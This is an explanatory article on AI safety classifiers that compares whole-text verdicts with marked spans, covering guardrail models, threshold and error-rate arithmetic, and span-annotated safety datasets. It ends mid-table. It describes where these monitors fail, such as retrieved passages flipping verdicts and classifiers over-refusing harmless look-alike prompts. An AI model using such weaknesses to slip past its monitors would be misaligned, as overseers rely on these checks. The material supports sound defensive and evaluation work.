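# Whole-Text Verdicts and Marked Spans as Outputs of AI Safety Classifiers

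## What a safety classifier can return

A safety classifier is a program that reads text and decides whether it breaks a policy, for example a ban on threats or on disclosing other people's data. Companies that run AI models use these classifiers to screen what users send to the main model, what the model sends back, or both. A classifier used this way is called a guardrail model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, its only job is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks.

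Most guardrail models return a verdict, which is one label for the whole text. Others return spans, which are continuous stretches of text, each with a start position, an end position and usually a label. The choice matters because the rest of the system can act only on what the classifier returns.

### Where the classifier sits

An input guard checks the user's message before the main model processes it, so blocking a message there saves the computation of running the main model. An output guard checks the response. It can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, but the system may have to hold the text back while the check runs.

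*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) writes the two guards as functions. For a user's query x and a model's response y, an input guard computes g(x) and an output guard computes g(x, y), and each returns safe or unsafe. The output guard also takes the query because a reply like "about two hours" can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the user asked. A query and response judged as one text form an exchange.

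Any part of the input can change the label, including material with no bearing on safety, and the label does not show which part changed it. She et al. took 6,795 harmful queries and attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each, imitating systems that fetch documents to help a model answer. Across five guardrail models, the passages changed the verdict on about 11% of queries and about 8% of exchanges. In 72% of the changed verdicts on queries, the guardrail had been right without the passages.

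### What happens after a flag

Once a classifier flags a text, the surrounding system can block the text, redact part of it, send it to a person, or let it through and log the event. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three settings, which developers choose separately for prompts and responses: block, mask, or detect without acting. Masking is available only with the filters for sensitive information. This makes sense because the sample record for a violence filter holds a type, a confidence level and a note that the filter detected something, none of which identifies the characters to mask.

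OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* recommends starting with the overall flag and using the finer results for logging, audit trails or human-review queues. It warns against blocking text automatically based on scores, since a refusal that discusses harmful content can also be flagged. When an application streams a response to the user as the model writes it, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the full output is available, and the user may already have read it.

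### One email in five formats

Suppose a bank's AI assistant receives this email:

> I'm Dana Reyes, account 4471-2093. Please read me my landlord's balance too.

The name and account number are the customer's own, and a bank expects to see both. The request is unusual because it asks for another person's balance. The table gives invented but typical outputs. Character positions start at zero, and a span's end position is that of the first character after it.

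| Format | Output for the email |
|---|---|
| Binary verdict | unsafe |
| Category | unsafe: privacy |
| Score | privacy 0.81, fraud 0.34, violence 0.00 |
| Labelled spans | "Dana Reyes", 4–14, person; "4471-2093", 24–33, account number; "read me my landlord's balance", 42–71, request for another person's data |
| Token scores | … "Please" 0.04, "read" 0.10, "me" 0.12, "my" 0.15, "landlord's" 0.64, "balance" 0.83, "too" 0.81 |

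A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a word or part of a word, but here each word counts as one token. Token scores mean different things in different systems. In this table, a token's score is the estimated probability that the email is unsafe, based only on the words up to that point, which is why "too" scores so high.

Commercial products often return several of these at once. OpenAI's moderation model gives an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In the sample output, for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. A developer who wants a stricter rule can set a lower threshold on the score, which a yes or no alone would not allow. However, the developer has to keep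 adjusting the threshold because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model.

Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data, is a good example of a classifier that returns labelled spans. OpenAI's (2026) model card for the filter shows a record for each span, containing its label, start and end positions, text and a placeholder to replace it. The filter has eight labels, including ones for names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. The surrounding system then decides whether to mask the span, replace it, raise an alert or send it for review. If the filter worked as intended on the bank email, the masked result would read "I'm [PRIVATE_PERSON], account [ACCOUNT_NUMBER]. Please read me my landlord's balance too." The odd request would remain after the personal data was removed, because none of the labels describes a request.

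A classifier can also apply a label to text outside the label's definition. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement of the filter, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date, although the model card limits that label to dates that identify a private person.

A single model can produce both kinds of output. In the test message on the model page for hivetrace's *GLiNER Guard*, the sender demands $500 for a named man, gives his email address and threatens to leak photos. The model returns the name and the address as spans and "unsafe" as the verdict, but it doesn't mark the threat. An operator who took the highlighted words as the reason for the verdict would be mistaken, because detecting personal data and judging safety are separate tasks. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, combine the tasks because companies often run personal-data detection and moderation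 as separate systems, and one model doing both in a single pass is cheaper and faster.

### How entity recognition marks spans

The technique behind most span detectors is older than guardrails. Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names of people, organisations and places in text. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a competition between sixteen such systems, use the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". A program marks the names by giving every word a tag. B means that the word begins a span, I that it continues one, and O that it lies outside any span:

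| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-organisation | O | B-person | O | O | B-location |

In the bank email, "Dana" would get B-person and "Reyes" I-person, and software reading the tags from left to right would join the two into one span. In the 2003 competition data, names normally start with I instead, and B appears only where one name directly follows another of the same type. Without the B tag, the software would read two adjacent names of the same type as one.

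*Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) proposed these tags for finding noun phrases. Tags depend on each other much less than brackets, the obvious alternative. Almost any sequence of tags gives a valid set of spans, and a simple local rule fixes the exceptions. Brackets have to pair up, and a program that makes local decisions can easily open one and never close it.

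Privacy Filter uses a fuller version of the scheme, with extra tags for the last word of a span and for a span of one word. Eight labels with four tags each, plus one tag for "outside", make 33 tags, so the model computes 33 scores for every token. A decoding step then picks the sequence of tags with the best total score, rather than the highest-scoring tag for each token separately, and rules out impossible sequences, such as an end with no beginning. Operators can adjust this step to favour longer and more frequent spans, so that the filter misses less personal data but masks more harmless text.

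Safety researchers borrowed entity recognition because much of what they look for is also a continuous stretch of words. A home address is already an entity, and a phrase that asks for help with a crime can be labelled in the same way. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) present *REMEDy*, a dataset of 6,011 prompts with marked spans. They treat the search for unsafe passages as sequence labelling and retrain two entity-recognition models to do it. One is a GLiNER model, which compares candidate spans with label descriptions in ordinary language instead of using fixed tags, so a developer can ask for "threat" as easily as for "person".

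The 2003 competition's format does not perfectly fit what Piano and colleagues do. The competition assumed that names do not overlap, and one tag per word cannot represent overlaps. Piano and colleagues need them because in "Explain how to steal from a church" they mark "steal from a church" as a criminal act and, inside it, "church" as the target. They also need a label for words that only look dangerous, such as "kill the lights", which they mark as harmless.

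### Converting one format into another

Artificial Analysis compared guardrail models on 7,232 prompts. The models' answers came in several formats, and Artificial Analysis reduced them all to safe or unsafe. This is easy to do, because a threshold turns a score into a verdict, and dropping the category from "unsafe: privacy" leaves "unsafe".

Turning many span or token scores into one verdict requires an aggregation rule. Piano and colleagues use a simple rule for their entity-recognition models: a prompt is benign if the model finds no spans or only spans labelled harmless, and malicious if it finds even one safety-violating span. For the bank email, this rule gives "unsafe" if the detector marks the request and the bank counts that label as a violation. If the bank also counted names and account numbers as violations, the rule would block every customer who signed an email. The rule and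 its list of labels therefore determine much of the safety policy.

The rule can also be learned. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for Arabic prompts in which an entity-recognition model detects 34 kinds of entity, including weapons, financial credentials and insults. The system appends the entities it finds to the prompt as plain text, and a second model classifies the result. Unlike the "any span" rule, the second model can give a weapon's name a lot of weight in one prompt and ignore it in another.

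Getting spans from a verdict is much harder than getting a verdict from spans. A text of n words contains n(n+1)/2 continuous stretches, so the twelve-word bank email contains 78. The verdict "unsafe" doesn't show which stretch is the problem, or whether any single stretch is a problem alone. A category narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the span. To find it, an operator needs another method, such as deleting words one at a time and watching the score, or asking a second model to point to the cause. The result depends on how good that method is. Token scores give partial information about location. The running score in the table jumps at "landlord's", which shows when the evidence became strong enough, but the request began three words earlier.

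### Measuring the errors

If 100 of 1,000 messages are unsafe, a classifier might flag 120 messages, 80 of them unsafe and 40 harmless.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 80/120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flagged, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flagged, here 40/900, or 4.4%. Some evaluators, including Artificial Analysis, report its complement, specificity, which is 95.6% here.

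Precision depends heavily on how rare unsafe messages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages are unsafe, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate catches 8 of them and flags 44 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 15%. The false positive rate is therefore a better guide to over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An F1 score from a test set that is half unsafe is a poor measure of how the classifier will perform on a service where nearly everyone is asking about their own balance.

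Precision, recall and F1 use the same formulas for spans as for messages, but they count spans and need a rule for when a predicted span is correct. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder accept only an exact match. A looser test uses intersection over union (IoU), the amount of text two spans share divided by the amount that either one covers. For example, if a human annotator marks "read me my landlord's balance" and the detector returns "my landlord's balance", the spans share three words and together cover five, so the IoU is 0.6. Piano and colleagues accept a span when its IoU exceeds 0.5, so this one would pass their test but count as an error under the exact-match rule. If the detector had returned "landlord's balance too", the spans would share two words out of six, and the IoU of 0.33 would fail both tests.

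### Where the positions part

Supporters of a single verdict argue that harm usually comes from a text as a whole, or from the exchange around it, so a classifier should judge everything together and the system should then allow or refuse it. Supporters of marked spans want the classifier to identify the offending words so that software can remove them and people can check them. Some designs score every token while a response is being written but act on one verdict, mainly to stop a bad response partway. People disagree about whether harm can be located in particular words at all; in the bank email, "landlord's" and "balance" are both harmless words. They also disagree about whether people and models can mark spans consistently enough to rely on, and whether masking a span is ever safer than refusing the request. Other disputes are about which output helps a reviewer reach the right decision,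 and whether marked words show an auditor the real reason for a decision or only a plausible one.

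## The case for one verdict on the whole text

People who favour a single verdict start from the decision the classifier has to support. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open guardrail model, lists the options for an incoming request: allow, block, log, route or escalate. Each option applies to the whole message. The bank's assistant either reads out the landlord's balance or doesn't, and a label for the whole email can guide that choice without a rule for combining marked spans into one decision.

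In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write the task as (y, c) = G(S, x). The guardrail G takes a set of policies S and a text x. It returns y, which is safe or unsafe, and c, the policy that the text breaks, if any. The system doesn't need the position of the violation in the text to act on an unsafe verdict. It blocks an unsafe prompt and sends a refusal, or discards an unsafe response and has the main model write another.

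Verdicts also take less work to collect. An annotator makes one choice per text, whereas marking spans also means choosing where each one starts and ends. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents Meta's first guardrail model, built from only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with a quarter of them held back for testing. Language models can also supply labels. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, for which several models voted on the unlabelled texts. Against a small human-labelled set, the voted safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9. Voting is simpler with verdicts than with spans, where someone first has to decide when two models have marked the same thing.

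### How the models reach a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that Inan and colleagues retrained to answer in a fixed format. Its prompt contains a list of harm categories, whose messages to judge, the conversation and the required output format. The model writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model should label the question "safe" and the answer "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.

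This format also yields a score. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" therefore serves as a score for the whole text.

Inan and colleagues wanted the model to apply only the categories listed in its instructions. In some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe", so a model that ignored the list would get those examples wrong. A developer can then remove a category, or describe a new one, without retraining the model.

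The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), covers 14 categories and also accepts images. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it still gives a two-line answer and classifies only the last message from the chosen speaker, using the earlier conversation as context. For the bank email, the most it could return is "unsafe" and "S7", the code for privacy.

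Most classifiers are not given the policy they enforce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples, and the classifier infers the boundary from them. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, instead takes a written policy along with the text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a decision.

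The policy can be short. The one Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests fits on a page. It separates requests for help causing harm from harmless mentions of a sensitive topic, such as news or fiction, and gives six examples. Asking how to build a pipe bomb violates the policy, but asking which terrorist attacks were the deadliest does not.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal version of the tool, scored 52.2%. These figures are low partly because of the scoring rule. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven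 policies, with independent errors, gets all seven right only 48% of the time. On two public datasets, both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and about 80% on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts.

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a reasoning model. Safety reasoning has also used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

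In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) regard generating text as a wasteful way to choose a label. Their model has 0.3 billion parameters and adapts the GLiNER family of entity-recognition models. It is an encoder, a network that reads the whole input at once and produces numbers instead of text. The input lists the names of the tasks and labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to be judged. The encoder's numbers at each marker reflect both the label and the text, and a small network converts them into a score for that label.

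GLiGuard checks prompt safety, response safety, whether the response is a refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules) in a single pass. On 64-token inputs, it took 26 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which generates its answer token by token, took 426. Google's ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but took only 85 milliseconds, because its whole answer is one "yes" or "no".

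Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six open models on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
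| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 |

The largest model has the lowest scores, so size predicts little here. Some weak results don't show in the averages. On responses from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, GLiGuard scored 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard. The five prompt sets leave out ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic and Qwen Team measured Llama Guard 4 at 51.3.

### Setting the threshold

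A score lets the operator decide how many false alarms to accept. To hold them at 1%, the operator scores a large sample of harmless messages from the service and sets the threshold at the score that only the top 1% reach. The operator can then run the classifier on known harmful messages to see how many it catches at that threshold. The bank email, with its privacy score of 0.81, would trigger a flag at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85.

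*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other methods to set the threshold. One picks the threshold with the highest Youden index (recall plus specificity minus one). The other uses the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them. It can still miss harmful messages outside that set, and a single harmful example with an unusually low score can lower the threshold so much that the classifier flags much of the harmless traffic.

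The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and one of specificity, which is a problem when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, gaining a point of recall catches 10 more harmful requests per million, while losing a point of specificity flags 9,990 more harmless ones.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for thresholds as well, applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to guardrails. For any miss rate that an operator will tolerate, the rule with the fewest false blocks takes the probability of the evidence if the request is harmful, divides it by the probability if the request is harmless, and blocks when the ratio is high enough. If the classifier's score rises with this ratio, no other rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat a plain threshold on the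 score.

Supporters of verdicts infer from this that cutting a text into spans and then combining them cannot outperform the best whole-text rule, since both start from the same text. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing classifier is close to that rule, and training on spans could still produce a better score. Ray also limits the result to cases where blocking doesn't change what happens next. If a blocked user or agent rephrases and tries again, error rates measured on a fixed set of messages no longer describe the system.

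Existing products differ widely in how they balance blocking harmful queries against allowing harmless ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several on high-risk medical questions. Small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.1% of the harmless queries, but it also blocked only 46% of the harmful ones.

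A threshold can also stop working when the kind of input changes. She et al. found that attaching even one retrieved document changed many verdicts, while further documents had little additional effect. An operator who sets the threshold on short chat messages should therefore set it again before using the classifier on prompts with attached documents.

### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

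The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of these 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, so precision is 8.3% and about eleven flags in twelve are wrong.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall from the example's 1% to about 0.09%. Raising recall to 100% would barely help, because it would add only 100 correct flags.

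The table applies the same arithmetic to published error rates. For Llama Guard 4, it uses the 69% recall and 11% false positive rate on English responses from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

| Error rates from | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, medical test | 46% | 0.1% | 460 | 999 | 32% |
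| ShieldGemma, medical test | 98% | 1.3% | 980 | 12,987 | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's test | 69% | 11% | 690 | 109,890 | 0.6% |

These rows are illustrations, not forecasts. Test sets often contain harmless texts that look dangerous, so a classifier may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on a test set. A false-alarm rate near 1% is plausible, because *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a classifier that flagged under 1.5% of prompts on average across seven harmless benchmarks. But that classifier flagged almost none of the mathematics and code prompts, and between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A bank's customers write messages more like Alpaca's prompts than like mathematics or code.

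In the worked example, refusing on a flag alone would turn away 9,990 harmless requests to stop 900 harmful ones. That makes sense if letting one harmful request through is more than about eleven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would accept that ratio for instructions on making a nerve agent, but probably not for a bank customer who mentions a landlord. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* points out that blocking also stops the main model from giving a better refusal of its own, one that fits the patient's situation.

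Supporters of verdicts can accept all of this, because a flag can start a second check instead of a refusal. OpenAI works this way in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the 900 harmful requests and wrongly confirms 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones. The service would refuse 810 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, which raises precision to 62%. Overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%, and the slower second model would read about 1% of the traffic. The 5% figure assumes that the second model can recognise the first one's mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second will confirm far more of the false alarms.

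### Complaints and replies

Over-refusal is the most common complaint about verdict models. Zaratiana and colleagues list harmless prompts that GLiGuard flagged. It labeled "Like a gun?" as violence, "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. The model responds to words with harmful associations and does not account for how the writer uses them.

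Builders of verdict models reply that better training examples can fix much of this. Qwen Team generates pairs of prompts with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model doesn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that many synthetic datasets contain too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Operators can also move the verdict from the prompt to the response. Meta points out that an output filter gives the main model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely, so the system censors the reply only if it is unsafe. In Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs, but it also caused more refusals. If GLiGuard detects that a response is a refusal, it sets the verdict to "safe", so a refusal that describes the harm doesn't trigger a flag.

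Another complaint is that an "unsafe" verdict doesn't identify what was wrong. The usual reply is to use finer categories. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their guardrail on 167 policies from 19 classification schemes. Categories help with diagnosis. If most false alarms at the bank carry the privacy code, the operator can raise the privacy threshold without changing the violence threshold.

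However, models choose the right category less reliably than they separate safe from unsafe. Across four test sets, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 84.8% of the time and the correct category 75.4% of the time. The figures for GPT-4o were 68.7% and 22.4%. Category labels can also introduce errors into the verdict. GLiGuard classifies a prompt as unsafe if either its safety label or its harm categories indicate a problem. Using this rule instead of the safety label alone raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts, and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more borderline cases. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard also give written reasons, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the decision.

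Policies also differ, so a verdict can be right under one and wrong under another. Qwen Team found that WildGuard scored 89.4 on the Aegis benchmark, which has a strict policy, but 72.1 on OpenAI's more permissive dataset. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 70.3 on Aegis and 82.1 on OpenAI's dataset. Policies differ more on prompts than on responses. Qwen Team suggests that under some benchmarks' policies, borderline prompts should pass and the main model should answer them safely, while under others they should be blocked at the start. Some labels are hard to defend under any policy. Zaratiana and colleagues found one benchmark label that marks a request to find a hit man as safe, and another that marks a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe.

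Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To create it, Qwen Team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one would be stricter than the other. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked a text as controversial if the strict and loose models labelled it differently. Developers can treat controversial text as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode.

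The choice of mode makes a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's dataset in strict mode, and 76.0 and 81.3 in loose mode. Qwen Team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the middle label, which scored 86.1 and 70.2, compared with 90.9 and 80.2 for the version with the label in the better mode for each dataset. Part of this gain may come from having two settings to choose between, which an adjustable threshold also provides. The label also marks texts on which two models disagreed, which may not be the texts on which people or companies disagree.

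A more direct option for developers who know their own policy is to write it down and supply it with each request. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers to provide their own categories, definitions and thresholds. This settles which policy applies, but the model can still misapply it, as the results on several simultaneous policies show.

When no category or policy settles a case, the system can still escalate it to a person instead of refusing. This protects harmless users only if reviewers can keep up. At thirty seconds per message, reviewing the 10,890 flags in the worked example would take about 91 hours. Reviewers would start with only a label and perhaps a score, so they would have to read the text to find out what caused the flag, which is quick for a twelve-word email but slow for a fifty-page document.

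## The case for marking the unsafe spans

Supporters of marked spans want the classifier to show the reviewer where the problem is. For the bank email, a span detector would mark "read me my landlord's balance" with a label such as "request for another person's data", and the reviewer could start there. Piano and colleagues make the same point about long chat logs, where one label for the whole conversation is of little use because a harmful request can sit among many ordinary turns.

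Marking a span also lets software act on only part of a message. It can mask a password and let the rest through, as filters for personal data already do. The person affected can also dispute a span more easily than a verdict. If the bank says only "unsafe: privacy", Dana Reyes can do little except insist that the email was fine, but if it points to the landlord's balance, Reyes can answer that the landlord gave permission. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) link explanations to European data protection law, which they read as creating a "right to explanation".

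The most ambitious claim for marking spans is that it improves the verdict itself. A model trained only on labels has to infer which words justified each label, and it may pick the wrong ones. That could be why GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?" as violence. Supporters expect that if annotators mark the words that matter, the model will learn how context changes their meaning. Several groups have tested this by training the same model with and without the spans.

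### Two hate speech datasets

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post on average, in posts that averaged 23 tokens.

Mathew and colleagues then averaged the annotators' highlights into target weights for the model's attention, which sets how much each token contributes to the model's representation of a text. During training, they penalised the model for wrong labels and for attention that differed from the target. With BERT, a widely used encoder, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) rose from 0.674 to 0.687. A bias score, which measures how well a model separates toxic from normal posts that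 mention the same group, rose more, from 0.762 to 0.807, where 0.5 is chance.

However, BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well after retraining, with token-level F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411. The better verdicts are therefore hard to attribute to the model's attention to the words people had marked.

A HateXplain highlight also has no label of its own, so it doesn't show what part a word plays in the offence. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, show why this matters with the sentence "Artists are parasites". It is an insult, but the policy they use bans dehumanising comparisons only when they target people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, which doesn't include profession. A model can't learn that condition from seeing "Immigrants are parasites" labelled as abusive.

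In the PLEAD dataset, annotators tagged 3,535 posts for the target, the protected characteristic and the type of abuse, such as a threat or a dehumanising comparison. A fixed rule computes the verdict from the tags alone, so the tags are the actual reason for it. Dehumanisation requires a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" has all three, while "Artists are parasites" lacks the protected characteristic and passes. Another tag marks words that reject someone else's hate, so "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" also passes.

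Calabrese and colleagues also show that a good F1 can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. They trained RoBERTa, another encoder, five times on labels alone, changing only the random starting point. Every run reached an F1 of about 80%, but accuracy on test sentences that mention a group positively ranged from 23% to 76%. Two runs with exactly the same F1 scored 63% and 23% on those sentences.

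But their own span model reached an F1 of only 74.8% on the yes-or-no question, below all five label-only runs. It generates the text of its spans, and sometimes that text isn't in the post. For a post about keeping foxes away from pets, it gave the target as "apes". *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) later found that professional moderators worked faster with PLEAD's tags, but those tags came from human annotators because the model's were wrong too often.

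### How REMEDy marks a prompt

Harmless prompts to an AI model often use violent words, a problem that is less common in hate speech. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a computer program. Piano and colleagues gave such prompts their own class, "doubtful", alongside "malicious" and "benign", in REMEDy, the dataset they published in August 2026. Of its 6,011 prompts, 3,000 are unsafe and 3,011 are safe, including the doubtful ones.

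Annotators mark spans in the malicious and doubtful prompts with 21 labels:

| Group | Labels | Example of a span |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 14, including crime, digital crime, violence, self-harm and harmful instrument | "create a deadly poison" (crime) |
| Target | 6: living being, organisation, location, physical object, digital entity, abstract idea | "software licensing", in a request to bypass it |
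| Neutral | 1: harmless | "best hacker movies" |

Annotators can mark one span inside another. Within "create a deadly poison", they also mark "deadly poison" as a harmful instrument, which explains why creating it is a crime. In the Python question, they label the alarming wording as harmless. Benign prompts have no spans.

The "harmless" label is the main difference from HateXplain, where annotators highlighted nothing in normal posts, so the dataset has no marked examples of alarming words used innocently. PLEAD comes closer to providing such examples, since its annotators also tagged targets and insults in posts that break no rule.

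Piano and colleagues took 5,287 of the prompts from existing safety datasets. People marked the first 1,000 by hand. For the rest, a language model proposed spans and people corrected them. To get more examples of rare labels such as drug trafficking, the researchers then added 724 prompts by having a language model paraphrase existing ones.

The three classes needed no annotation because each prompt inherited its class from its source dataset. This saved work, but if the doubtful prompts come from a few collections with a recognisable style, a model can learn the style instead of judging the request.

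### Finding the spans

Piano and colleagues retrained four general language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to write a class and a list of labelled spans for each prompt. They also retrained two smaller entity-recognition models, GLiNER and NuNER-Zero, which return only spans. The verdicts for these two come from the "any span" rule, which classifies a prompt as malicious if the model marks at least one safety-violating span.

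This rule doesn't settle what to do when the detector finds a target, such as "church", but no harmful act. It is also more likely to flag harmless texts as they get longer. If a detector wrongly marks 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the rule will flag about 39% of harmless fifty-sentence documents.

PLEAD's tags determine the class through the rule. The four language models instead write the class themselves and list spans with it, so a model could answer "benign" and still list a crime underneath.

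The table shows F1 on held-out REMEDy prompts at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The "with label" columns also require the right label. Strict scoring requires a model to find the harmless phrases in doubtful prompts, while relaxed scoring allows it to leave those prompts unmarked.

| Model | Strict: span | Strict: with label | Relaxed: span | Relaxed: with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, retrained | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
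| Mistral-7B, retrained | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, retrained | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, retrained | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NuNER-Zero, retrained | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GLiNER-large, retrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, not retrained | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not retrained | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The entity-recognition models score well below the retrained language models under strict scoring but almost match them under relaxed scoring, so they are worse at recognising innocent uses of alarming words than at locating harm. The two lowest-scoring models were given only a few examples in their instructions, so they score lower partly because they had little exposure to REMEDy's labels and conventions.

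Offensive language was the hardest label. When models mislabeled it, they used "hateful or discriminatory act" about 45% of the time, which is a serious mistake for a company that tolerates swearing but bans hate speech.

Piano and colleagues also tested the models on HateXplain. Llama 3.1-8B found 70% of the human highlights at the usual IoU threshold and 95% at a threshold of 0.1. The higher figure means little because, if the 5.5 highlighted tokens in a 23-token post form one stretch, a model can pass the 0.1 threshold by marking the entire post, which gives an IoU of about 0.24. The extra words don't lower recall either.

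### Does span training improve the verdict?

To isolate the effect of the spans, Piano and colleagues trained three of the models in three ways: on labels alone, on labels and all spans except the harmless ones, and on labels and all spans. The last column below gives accuracy on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The other columns give F1.

| Model and training | REMEDy | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuard test | Look-alikes |
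|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, labels only | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemma2-9B, no harmless spans | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-9B, all spans | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
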